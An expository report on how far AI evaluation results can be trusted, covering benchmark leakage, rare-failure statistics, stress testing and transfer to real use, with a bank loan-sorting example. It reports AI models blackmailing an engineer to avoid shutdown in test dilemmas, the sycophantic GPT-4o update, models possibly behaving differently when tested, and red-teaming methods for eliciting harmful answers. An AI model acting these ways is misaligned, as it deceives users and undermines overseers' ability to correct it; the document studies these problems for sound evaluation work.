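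NIST took comments on its AI 800-2 draft until the end of March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented researchers' work on the reliability of AI agents. Agents are harder to test than models that answer one question because they take many steps and use tools. The international network NAAIMES (2026) left agents out of its guide and referred readers to AI 800-2 and other work.

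The second document, AI 800-3, covers statistics. It recommends that evaluators state whether a score measures benchmark accuracy, meaning accuracy on the fixed questions, or generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on all similar questions. They should then calculate an interval for that kind of accuracy and disclose their assumptions. For one run of the erratic model, the margin of error would be 2.0 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.6 points for generalized accuracy. Two models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark even though the evidence is too weak to show that they differ on similar questions.

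NIST also demonstrates a method called a generalized linear mixed model on data from 22 language models and three benchmarks. In its simplest form, the method gives each language model $i$ an ability $a_i$ and each question $j$ a difficulty $d_j$, and relates them to the chance $p_{ij}$ of a correct answer:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j$$

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly if its ability equals the question's difficulty, and a 90% chance if its ability is 2.2 higher. Because the method uses all 22 models' results on each question, it can produce narrower intervals than a simple average if its assumptions hold. It can also identify unexpectedly difficult questions, so that someone can check the answer key for errors.

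A report could follow both documents and still describe a test unrelated to loan files. The documents mainly help a reader see exactly what the evaluator claims and repeat the work. People who treat tests as partial evidence need this information most, because they have to fit the claim into a larger argument.

### How test items leak

The most demanding way to check whether a result can be reproduced is to repeat the test with new items. If a model has learned the old items, it will score lower on new ones of equal difficulty, even though rerunning the old test would give the same high score every time.

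Test items can leak into training data without anyone acting dishonestly. Researchers usually publish a benchmark so that others can use it. People then copy the items to other websites, discuss the answers and quote examples in papers. When developers collect text from the web to train the next model, they collect the items too. Some items, such as exam questions or fixes to open-source software, were public before they became part of a benchmark. An evaluator who sends secret items to a commercial service also reveals them to the vendor, which might store them. Filters that remove exact copies from the training text do not catch translations or paraphrases.

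Keeping the items secret is the obvious defence. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation reports the best scores only on tasks it does not release to the public. But outsiders cannot check secret items for errors or rerun the test themselves. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing 112 of their 544 prompts. The models rank in almost the same order on the public prompts as on the full set (a correlation of 0.97), so outsiders can at least check the ranking.

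### The GSM1k replication

In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI tested for leaks by writing a new version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K had been public since 2021, and nearly every developer reported a score on it. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* describes the new version, GSM1k, which has about 1,200 problems that people wrote without help from language models. The researchers matched the new problems to the old ones in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them.

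Some models scored as much as 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. With sets of this size and scores around 80%, chance could explain a gap of about 3 points, so the largest drops were real. Several model families did worse on the new problems at almost every model size. Models that were more likely to reproduce the text of GSM8K problems tended to lose more, which suggests that memorization was part of the cause.

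The leading models of the time may also have seen the old problems, but they solved new ones about as well. Critics of benchmarks can cite the study as evidence that the public score overstated the ability of some models and that nobody could have told which ones from the score alone. Supporters of testing can reply that a better test solved the problem. The models are now obsolete, so the size of the gap is little guide to current ones, but the method remains the clearest way to check whether a score carries over to new items of the same kind.

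### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

More recently, the benchmark SWE-bench Verified lost its value through both leaks and faulty scoring. In each task, a model must repair a fault in a real open-source program from a description of the fault, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI had helped to improve the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each task, and it became a standard part of announcements of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using it and advised other developers to do the same.

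OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The company audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests were so narrow that they rejected correct repairs. One task's tests, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not asked for.

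The engineers audited tasks that were hard for a strong model, so the share of flawed tasks is lower across the whole benchmark, at about 82 of 500, or 16%. If a model could not legitimately pass any of those 82, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score had already reached 80.9%.

OpenAI then checked whether the tasks had leaked into models' training data. It had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for up to 15 turns about each task. GPT-5 knew the answers, so a further check made sure it had not given them away. All three models could recall the original repair or the exact wording for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did so given only the task's identification number.

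A model can solve a flawed task if the information missing from the description has leaked into its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, while the best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months. Leaks did not necessarily cause that rise, because earlier models may also have remembered some tasks. But a buyer could no longer tell whether a higher score reflected better programming or better memory of the test.

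Anyone with the right setup could have reproduced the 80.9%, so reruns would not have uncovered either problem. The case is among the best evidence for the critics' view, and it comes from OpenAI, which had used the benchmark to promote its own models. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, though it found some leaks there too, which were rarer and less complete.

### What a reproducible report contains

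In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) proposes that every report state at least the purpose of the test and the uses it applies to, the method, the model and its settings, and the limits and uncertainty of the result. A report has to be more specific for someone to repeat the work, and the details it needs depend on the kind of repeat. The last column assumes a score of about 90% on 500 items, with one run per item.

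| Repeat | What the report must contain | How far apart the two scores may be |
|---|---|---|
| The same tester runs the test again | Exact model version, all settings, number of runs, the answer to every item | 2.8 points for the erratic model, none for the consistent one |
| Someone else runs the test | Also the full prompt, tools, treatment of earlier reasoning, scoring code, items left out, and dates | The same, if the vendor still offers that version |
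| Someone writes new items | Also how the evaluator chose and grouped the items, the checks for leaks, and every other prompt or version tried | 3.7 points for independent items, about 7 for groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3 |

The evaluator should state these tolerances before anyone repeats the test. Otherwise the vendor and the bank can disagree about whether a 5-point fall is noise or a failure.

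The vendor cannot print secret test items in its report, but it could give them to an outside laboratory that agrees to run them for the bank and publish the score, whatever it is. The bank would then have to trust the laboratory instead of the vendor's own account of the results.

In its entry, the vendor might then report that the model answered 90% of 500 unpublished items correctly, that the items came from 50 documents, and that the margin of error for similar documents is about 5 points. The vendor would add that it fixed the prompt before the test, after trying four others on separate items, and would attach all the answers and the scoring code. If the vendor will supply only the 90% figure, the bank cannot check it and should give it little weight compared with the results on the bank's own 1,000 files.

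## What a finite test shows about rare failures

Even a reproducible score gives little information about mistakes too rare to appear in the test. Suppose that all 100 of the loan sorter's errors on the bank's 1,000 files were ordinary ones, such as overlooking a missing payslip, and that the model never made the error the bank fears most, which is marking a file complete because of another customer's tax return. That error could lead the bank to lend based on someone else's income. Its managers will want to know how often the error might still happen, given that it appeared in none of the 1,000 files.

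### Too many inputs to test

Each additional token multiplies the number of possible texts by the size of the vocabulary, so there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Nearly all of these are gibberish, so counting kinds of loan file is fairer. Suppose files differ in 20 yes-or-no ways that could matter to the model, such as whether the tax return is signed, whether a page is upside down and whether there are two applicants. There are then 2²⁰, or about a million, kinds of file. The bank's 1,000 tests cover at most one kind in 1,000, and at 20,000 files a year the bank would need 52 years to receive a million files. With 40 such differences, there would be about a trillion kinds.

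Testers of ordinary software deal with this problem by dividing inputs into classes and testing a few from each. This works if the program handles every input in a class the same way. When a payroll program applies the same line of code to every salary between $50,000 and $100,000, a few tests inside the range and at its edges are enough, and a programmer can read the code to confirm that the same line applies throughout.

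A language model has no such line of code to read, and its behaviour can vary a great deal within a class. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Kelly and colleagues at Google found similar variation among near-identical questions. Classes still help in planning a sample, but the bank has to test many files in each one.

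### The rule of three

Suppose the model makes the wrong-customer mistake on a share $p$ of files. If the bank tests $n$ independent files, the chance that it sees no such mistake is $(1-p)^n$. The bank can then look for the largest $p$ that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

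The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 1,000 tests with no failures, it gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 60 wrong files in 20,000.

The figure of 60 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. But the bank should also expect a clean result if the model does make the mistake, but rarely. If the model makes it on one file in 5,000, which comes to four times a year, a set of 1,000 tests has an 82% chance of missing it.

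| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Tests needed if one fails | Time to receive enough files for the clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 4 working days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 18 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 15 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.7 million | 150 years |

Running a model 300,000 times is affordable, but a clerk who spent six minutes checking each answer would need 15 years. Dividing the tests into classes also raises the ceiling on the failure rate for each class. If the bank spread its 1,000 files evenly over 20 classes, each class would have 50, and a clean result in a class would rule out only failure rates above about 6%.

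The top rows of the table support the view that behavioural testing can validate a model. Many business uses can tolerate a serious mistake in one file in 100 or even 1,000, especially if someone reviews the files afterwards, and a bank can test for mistakes at those rates in weeks. The bottom rows support controlling the model's use instead.

### Near-duplicates and hostile users

The rule of three applies only when the tests are independent. Suppose the bank's staff had made the 1,000 test files by taking 100 real ones and producing ten versions of each with different names and amounts. If the model treats all ten versions alike, the bank has in effect run only 100 tests, and the ceiling rises to 3%, or 600 files a year. If the correlation between versions is 0.3, the 1,000 files count as about 270 independent ones, and the ceiling is 1.1%, or about 220 files a year.

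If the model passes every test, correlation between similar questions is harder to correct for, because the bank has no failures from which to estimate it. The bank could use an estimate from the model's more common mistakes. The correlation between versions of a question was low for the best models in the Google study, so near-duplicates may provide more evidence than they seem to. But nobody knows whether rare mistakes would follow the same pattern.

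The rule also assumes that the test files are a random sample of the files the model will receive, but people who want to deceive the model choose which files to send. Suppose an odd page layout makes the model accept the wrong person's tax return, and the layout appears by accident in one file in 100,000. An applicant who discovers it can use it every time. Even 300,000 tests on ordinary files without a failure would give no protection against this person.

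Attackers can also try repeatedly. A trick that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts, so the bank would benefit from limiting resubmissions. The sample would also be unrepresentative if the bank moved into a new kind of lending, or if the model recognised tests and behaved differently in them.

### An older argument about software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could show, with a practical amount of testing, that a program met failure targets of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per hour. By the rule of three, a bound of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand machines in parallel would still need 340 years.

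Butler and Finelli also rejected two ways around the problem. The first is to use reliability growth models, which predict how rare failures will become from how the gaps between them lengthen as programmers fix faults. These models also need far too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, so that if one version fails, another may still work. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 hours and their failures are independent, they fail together only once in a million hours. But engineers would have to know that the failures are independent, and confirming that by experiment takes as much testing as measuring the pair's failure rate directly.

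In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They noted that an extreme dependability requirement is more often impossible to demonstrate than to meet. A program may be good enough to fly an aircraft even if no one can prove it by testing. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for some safety-critical systems had prompted the earlier paper.

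One response is to claim less. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

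Another option is to add other kinds of evidence. In a later paper, *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini called for more rigour in using evidence about how developers built a system. This is close to the view that tests are one part of a wider argument.

Engineers can also design a system so that it needs less testing. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend using few interacting components with simple failure behaviour, so that mathematical methods can analyse them. A bank can't design a language model this way, but it can design the software around it this way. A short program that compares the tax number on each return with the one on the application would stop most wrong-customer mistakes, as long as it took the number from the document and not the model's summary.

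The 1993 arithmetic does not depend on how a program works, so it applies unchanged to language models. But testers can also learn how close a language model came to failing a test it passed, which they usually can't learn about a flight-control program. A language model assigns a probability to every answer, including the wrong ones it didn't give, and testers can use these probabilities to find near misses.

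### Extrapolating from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a forecasting method based on this idea. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that the prompt produces a given unwanted behaviour. A prompt that passed once might still have a 1% chance of failing, which could be estimated by running it many times or from the model's token probabilities.

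The tester draws a sample of prompts, measures the elicitation probability of each, and keeps the ten highest. The method then fits a straight line that relates how high these probabilities are to how rare such prompts are, and extends the line to the number of prompts expected in use. For an elicitation probability $p$, the score is

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and the line is

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

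where $1/n$ is the share of prompts that score $\psi$ or higher, and the tester estimates $a$ and $b$ from the ten points. In practice, this means that $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has one of 1%. In base 10, $-\log p$ has fallen from 3 to 2, a factor of two-thirds, so the forecast keeps multiplying by two-thirds:

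| Number of prompts | $-\log_{10} p$ | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1.33 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 0.89 | 13% (forecast) |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of them, the Gumbel pattern, and give theoretical reasons to expect it. Data from so few prompts can't confirm that the pattern holds for far larger numbers of prompts.

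In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to get instructions for making that substance. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from samples of at most 1,000 prompts and compared them with results on much larger sets. They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts in the sample. In the table, an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

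| Forecast | Average error | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The share was 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the result for 90,000. That is impressive for failures that the sample might not contain. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been wrong by factors in the thousands. These misses are less alarming because many of the probabilities were tiny, and in absolute terms the average error was under 2 percentage points. Low forecasts matter because they create false confidence, and the method's forecasts were too low in 34%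 of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key word, and the average error for the highest elicitation probability was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. They also gave the model ordinary instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. The average error in that test was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

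The bank's extrapolation from 1,000 files to 20,000 is modest by these standards, but the assumption behind it is the weaker part. Jones and colleagues note as limits of their study that they drew the small and large sets from the same source and that their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. Their largest sets were also at most 1,000 times the size of the samples, while popular services handle billions of prompts a day.

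Many small risks can also add up without any single prompt being dangerous. If each of 20,000 files in a year has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering the mistake, the chance of at least one mistake that year is 86%. The bank would have trouble finding such risks by rerunning files, because 100 runs of one file would show no mistakes 99% of the time. Unless the vendor reveals the model's probabilities, the bank can't see which files came close to triggering the mistake.

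### Measuring a small probability

Later research has tried to measure such small probabilities with fewer runs. To show why this matters, Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

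An automatic grader judged the answers, and its mistakes also add up over 10,000 samples. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. The result for Olmo suggests that this grader's false-positive rate was lower than that, but anyone who measures rare failures needs to know that rate.

To save runs, Angell and colleagues use a technique called importance sampling. They change the model's internal activity to make a deliberately unsafe version, draw answers from that, and correct for having done so. With $k$ answers, the estimate is

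$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability of answer $x_i$ under the real model, $q(x_i)$ is its probability under the unsafe version, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. Suppose the unsafe version gives 250 harmful answers in 500 samples and is 5,000 times as likely as the real model to give each of them. Every harmful answer then counts as 1/5,000, and the estimate is 250/5,000 divided by 500, or one in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples, the tester would have seen no harmful answer at all 95% of the time. In their experiments, the estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

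The unsafe version has to fail in the same ways as the real one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the estimate becomes erratic or collapses if the unsafe version rarely takes some route to failure that the real model does take. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a second model. It samples from the original and uses signals from inside the model to repeatedly shift effort towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for the failure.

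A bank that rents a closed model cannot do any of this, because it has no access to the model's internals. It could ask the vendor for such estimates, but a precise estimate for one prompt covers only that prompt. Angell and colleagues call a single estimate a poor guide to behaviour in use, though they report that estimates for many requests can predict the average and worst risk on new ones.

### Searching for failures

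In a stress test, the tester looks for failures rather than trying to take a representative sample. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare events happen from exploring what they are like. Stress tests are a form of exploration, but people often misread their results as failure rates.

At the bank, a tester might build 100 files in which the tax return belongs to a relative with the same name as the applicant. If the model marks 30 of them complete, the bank learns that the wrong-customer mistake is possible and what can cause it, neither of which showed up in the 1,000 ordinary files.

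The bank can now estimate how often this mistake happens by counting how often its cause occurs. Suppose its records show that 40 of last year's 20,000 files contained a relative's tax return. At a 30% failure rate, the model would get 12 of them wrong each year, or between 8 and 16 given the margin of error on 100 tests. This fits the earlier clean result, because at that rate a random sample of 1,000 files would contain no such mistakes 55% of the time. The estimate is much more useful than a range from 0 to 60, but it covers only one cause. Clerks may also put a stranger's return in the wrong file, so the upper limit for all causes together is still 60.

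The example shows why a bank should do both kinds of testing, but somebody has to think of relatives with the same name. Jones and colleagues point out that automated searches can miss a failure by looking in the wrong place, or find failures too rare to occur in practice. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety because nobody knows what share of the dangerous inputs it reached.

### Interest rates and the 2023 bank failures

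The Federal Reserve's annual test of bank capital is also repeatable, but it covered the wrong conditions. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on March 10, 2023, after rising interest rates had reduced the value of its bonds. Investors pay less for an old bond when new ones pay more interest. The severe scenarios in the Federal Reserve's *2022 Stress Test Scenarios* (2022) and *2023 Stress Test Scenarios* (2023) had assumed that rates would fall.

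| | Three-month Treasury rate |
|---|---|
| Severe scenario for 2022 | Stays near zero for three years |
| Baseline scenario for 2022 | Rises to about 1.5% over three years |
| What happened | Rose from 0.4% in March 2022 to nearly 5% a year later |
| Severe scenario for 2023, published before the failures | Falls to near zero by the third quarter |

By the middle of 2022, interest rates had already passed the severe scenario's values "by a wide margin", according to the American Bankers Association's *2022 Stress Test Results and Emerging Headwinds* (2022).

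The Fed's 2022 stress test did include higher Treasury rates in a separate market shock, but that shock applied only to banks with large trading operations. In 2023, the Fed added an exploratory shock with higher inflation for the largest banks, but the results did not count towards their capital requirements. CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023), a reprinted Bloomberg report, found that only the 2013 and 2015 tests had included a scenario with a rapid rise in rates. All 31 banks passed the 2015 test.

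Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, explained the pattern in an October 2023 speech, *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*. Fed policy requires the severe scenario to include unemployment of at least 10% and a steep fall in house prices, and interest rates have historically fallen in such conditions. Barr concluded that a single scenario cannot cover the plausible risks.

A better scenario would probably not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank would not have had its first stress test until 2024. The exploratory shock might have missed the problem anyway. Barr reported that the largest banks generally did better under this shock than under the main one, but the exploratory shock left out unrealised losses from interest rates, the kind that had hurt the bank. Testers can therefore choose the right scenario and still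 measure the wrong thing. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) found that examiners should have looked closely at the risk from rising rates, which they could have done without a stress test.

The Fed's scenarios have 28 variables, which would give about 268 million combinations even if each variable could only rise or fall. Barr still thinks a fairly small number of scenarios may be enough, because banks have only a few business models and a limited number of variables drive their losses. This is the argument for dividing inputs into classes, and it is much stronger for banks than for language models. An economist can explain why a bank that survives a 30% fall in house prices should survive a 20% fall, but nobody can similarly explain why a model that handles one wording of a prompt should handle another.

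Barr also warned that a predictable test encourages banks to hold the assets it treats leniently, much as developers tune models to a public benchmark. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Fed's board voted 6–1 in September 2026 to seek public comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years. Outsiders will have a better chance to notice a missing risk, but banks will also know more about the test in advance.

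### What would show how far to trust a forecast

Researchers who forecast rare failures have mostly checked their methods on prompts they generated themselves. A developer could run a much harder test. Before releasing a model, it would publish a forecast of how often several kinds of failure will occur in the first 100 million conversations, with a range for each. An outside group would then search a random sample of those conversations and publish every comparison between the forecast and what it found, including those where the forecast was wrong.

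The group would need a grader with a known rate of false alarms. It would also need to report results for hostile users separately, since forecasts could succeed for ordinary users and fail for attackers. Finally, it would need a fair way to score forecasts of very small numbers, where being wrong by a factor of 1,000 barely changes the absolute error. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scores for this purpose. If forecasts stayed accurate across a 100,000-fold range in the number of prompts, and across several models and updates, a buyer would have good reason to trust the next forecast. If they failed mainly after updates or when users changed their habits, more tests of the same kind would not fix them.

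The loan-sorting bank could do a small version of this in its first year. It expects about 12 wrong-customer mistakes caused by relatives with the same name, though chance alone could put the count anywhere from about 5 to 19. If it found 40, it would know that it had misjudged either the failure rate or how often relatives' documents turn up. To count the mistakes, the bank would have to compare tax numbers in all 20,000 files. If it can do that at the end of the year, it should do it before each lending decision instead.

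Nobody can run this kind of check on a failure that must never happen. Developers would have to show that the method works for milder failures and then argue that the worst ones follow the same curve.

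## Whether behaviour under test carries over to real use

Even a large, repeatable test can be misleading about how a model will perform in real use. Real users may behave differently from the people or programs in the test, and developers may measure something other than what users need. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 includes some predictions that were badly wrong and some that were close.

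### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

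The update had been through OpenAI's usual checks, which the company described a week later in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Question sets on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |
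| A test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

OpenAI had to choose between the good numbers and the testers' unease. It went with the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test is the most troubling part because it was evidence from real use. It measured things like thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between two answers, and how much they used the product. Users who enjoy being agreed with may well click thumbs-up on bad advice. The update had also added these ratings to the signals that OpenAI rewarded in training, so OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval and then judged it partly on that approval.

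OpenAI also found that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and suspected that combining them caused the harm. A bank could make the same mistake by testing a new prompt and a new document scanner separately, then launching both together.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. The sycophancy tests should catch this fault if it returns, but only the other two changes have much chance of catching a fault that nobody has identified yet.

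This is one company's account of one failure, so it can't establish how often tests mislead. It does show that monitoring can catch a problem quickly, since OpenAI recognised this one within two days of the full release.

### Medical advice with and without people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) is a randomised trial that measured how much a model's performance drops when members of the public use it. (Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. The 1,298 British participants imagined themselves in a scenario, named the conditions they thought relevant, and chose what to do on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models, while a control group used whatever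 they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios straight to the models. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
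| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out something important, and only seven of those 16 participants supplied more details later. Participants were also poor at picking out the correct conditions from the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.2 per conversation, about a third of them correct.

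The control group's odds of naming conditions correctly were 1.76 times those of participants who used the models. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

Two common kinds of test would not have predicted how well people did when using the models. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. They also had language models play the patients in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios from the human users.

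The models date from 2024, and participants were acting out illnesses they didn't have. Current models might ask better questions. The researchers expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit.

The trial's relevance to a bank depends on the application. The loan sorter receives a complete file and returns one word, so it is close to the model working alone. The system that answers officers' questions about the lending manual is much closer to the trial, because an officer might ask how many years of tax returns an applicant needs without mentioning that the applicant is self-employed. A test built from well-formed questions would not include that omission.

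### Training on situations like the test

A developer can also improve a test score without much changing how the model behaves elsewhere. In earlier experiments, AI models sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop Anthropic's models from doing this.

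Researchers generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the model behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

Training on test dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, so a misbehaviour rate of 1% on the dilemmas is weak evidence that a model behaves well elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call this training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

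The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations looked nothing like the test, where the model itself has to act. The model trained on 3 million tokens of them did about as well on the test as the one trained on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice conversations also had the best overall result for misbehaviour in an audit.

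Two models could therefore both score about 1% even though only one had improved in general. Leaked test items don't explain the difference, because the test-like dilemmas were new. A buyer who sees such a score needs to ask whether the developer trained on similar cases, and how the model did on tests the developer kept out of training.

Something similar seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model. Anthropic trained it on dilemmas like those in the test, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on such dilemmas.

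These audits are also tests, so the study doesn't measure behaviour in real use. But an improvement that doesn't carry over from one test to another is unlikely to appear when customers use the model.

### Benchmark scores and users' choices

Some researchers compare how models rank on benchmarks with how they rank among users. The results vary a great deal by task.

*Copilot Arena* (2025) ranked models using the choices programmers made between them during their own coding work. It reports that this ranking had a correlation of 0.1 or less with most fixed coding benchmarks, but 0.62 with the coding section of Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers. This suggests that fixed benchmarks miss much of what programmers want.

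However, the comparison covered only about ten models, so a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The benchmarks might be anywhere from useless to fairly good at predicting programmers' choices.

*Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports a much closer match between benchmark scores and people's votes for Basque models. Average scores on Basque benchmarks had a correlation above 0.80 with the votes. The match was particularly close for several tests written in Basque rather than translated from English. Spanish benchmarks showed no correlation on average.

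People's votes are also only a proxy for success. A programmer may pick a faulty suggestion, and many users liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) instead examines practical results in 28 documented cases from education, healthcare and software engineering. Systems with strong benchmark scores often failed to bring reliable benefits. The review supports caution, but 28 cases can't give a failure rate, and disappointing deployments may attract more study than uneventful ones.

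### Predicting the effect of a change

Once a system is running, its owner mostly needs to know whether a change that improves the test score will also improve results for users. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, points out that this is a separate question from whether the test agrees with human judgement. Schultzberg borrows the method for answering it from medicine. Medical researchers ask whether drugs that improve a quick measurement, such as a blood test, also help patients live longer. They need results from many drug trials, because each trial gives only one effect on the measurement and one on survival.

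For an AI product, each past change supplies a pair: the change in the test score and the change in the outcome for users. The strength of the link is $R^2$, the share of the variation in user outcomes that the test results explain. Measurement noise makes the link look weaker than it is:

$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = \kappa_S \times \kappa_Y \times R^2_{\text{true}}$$

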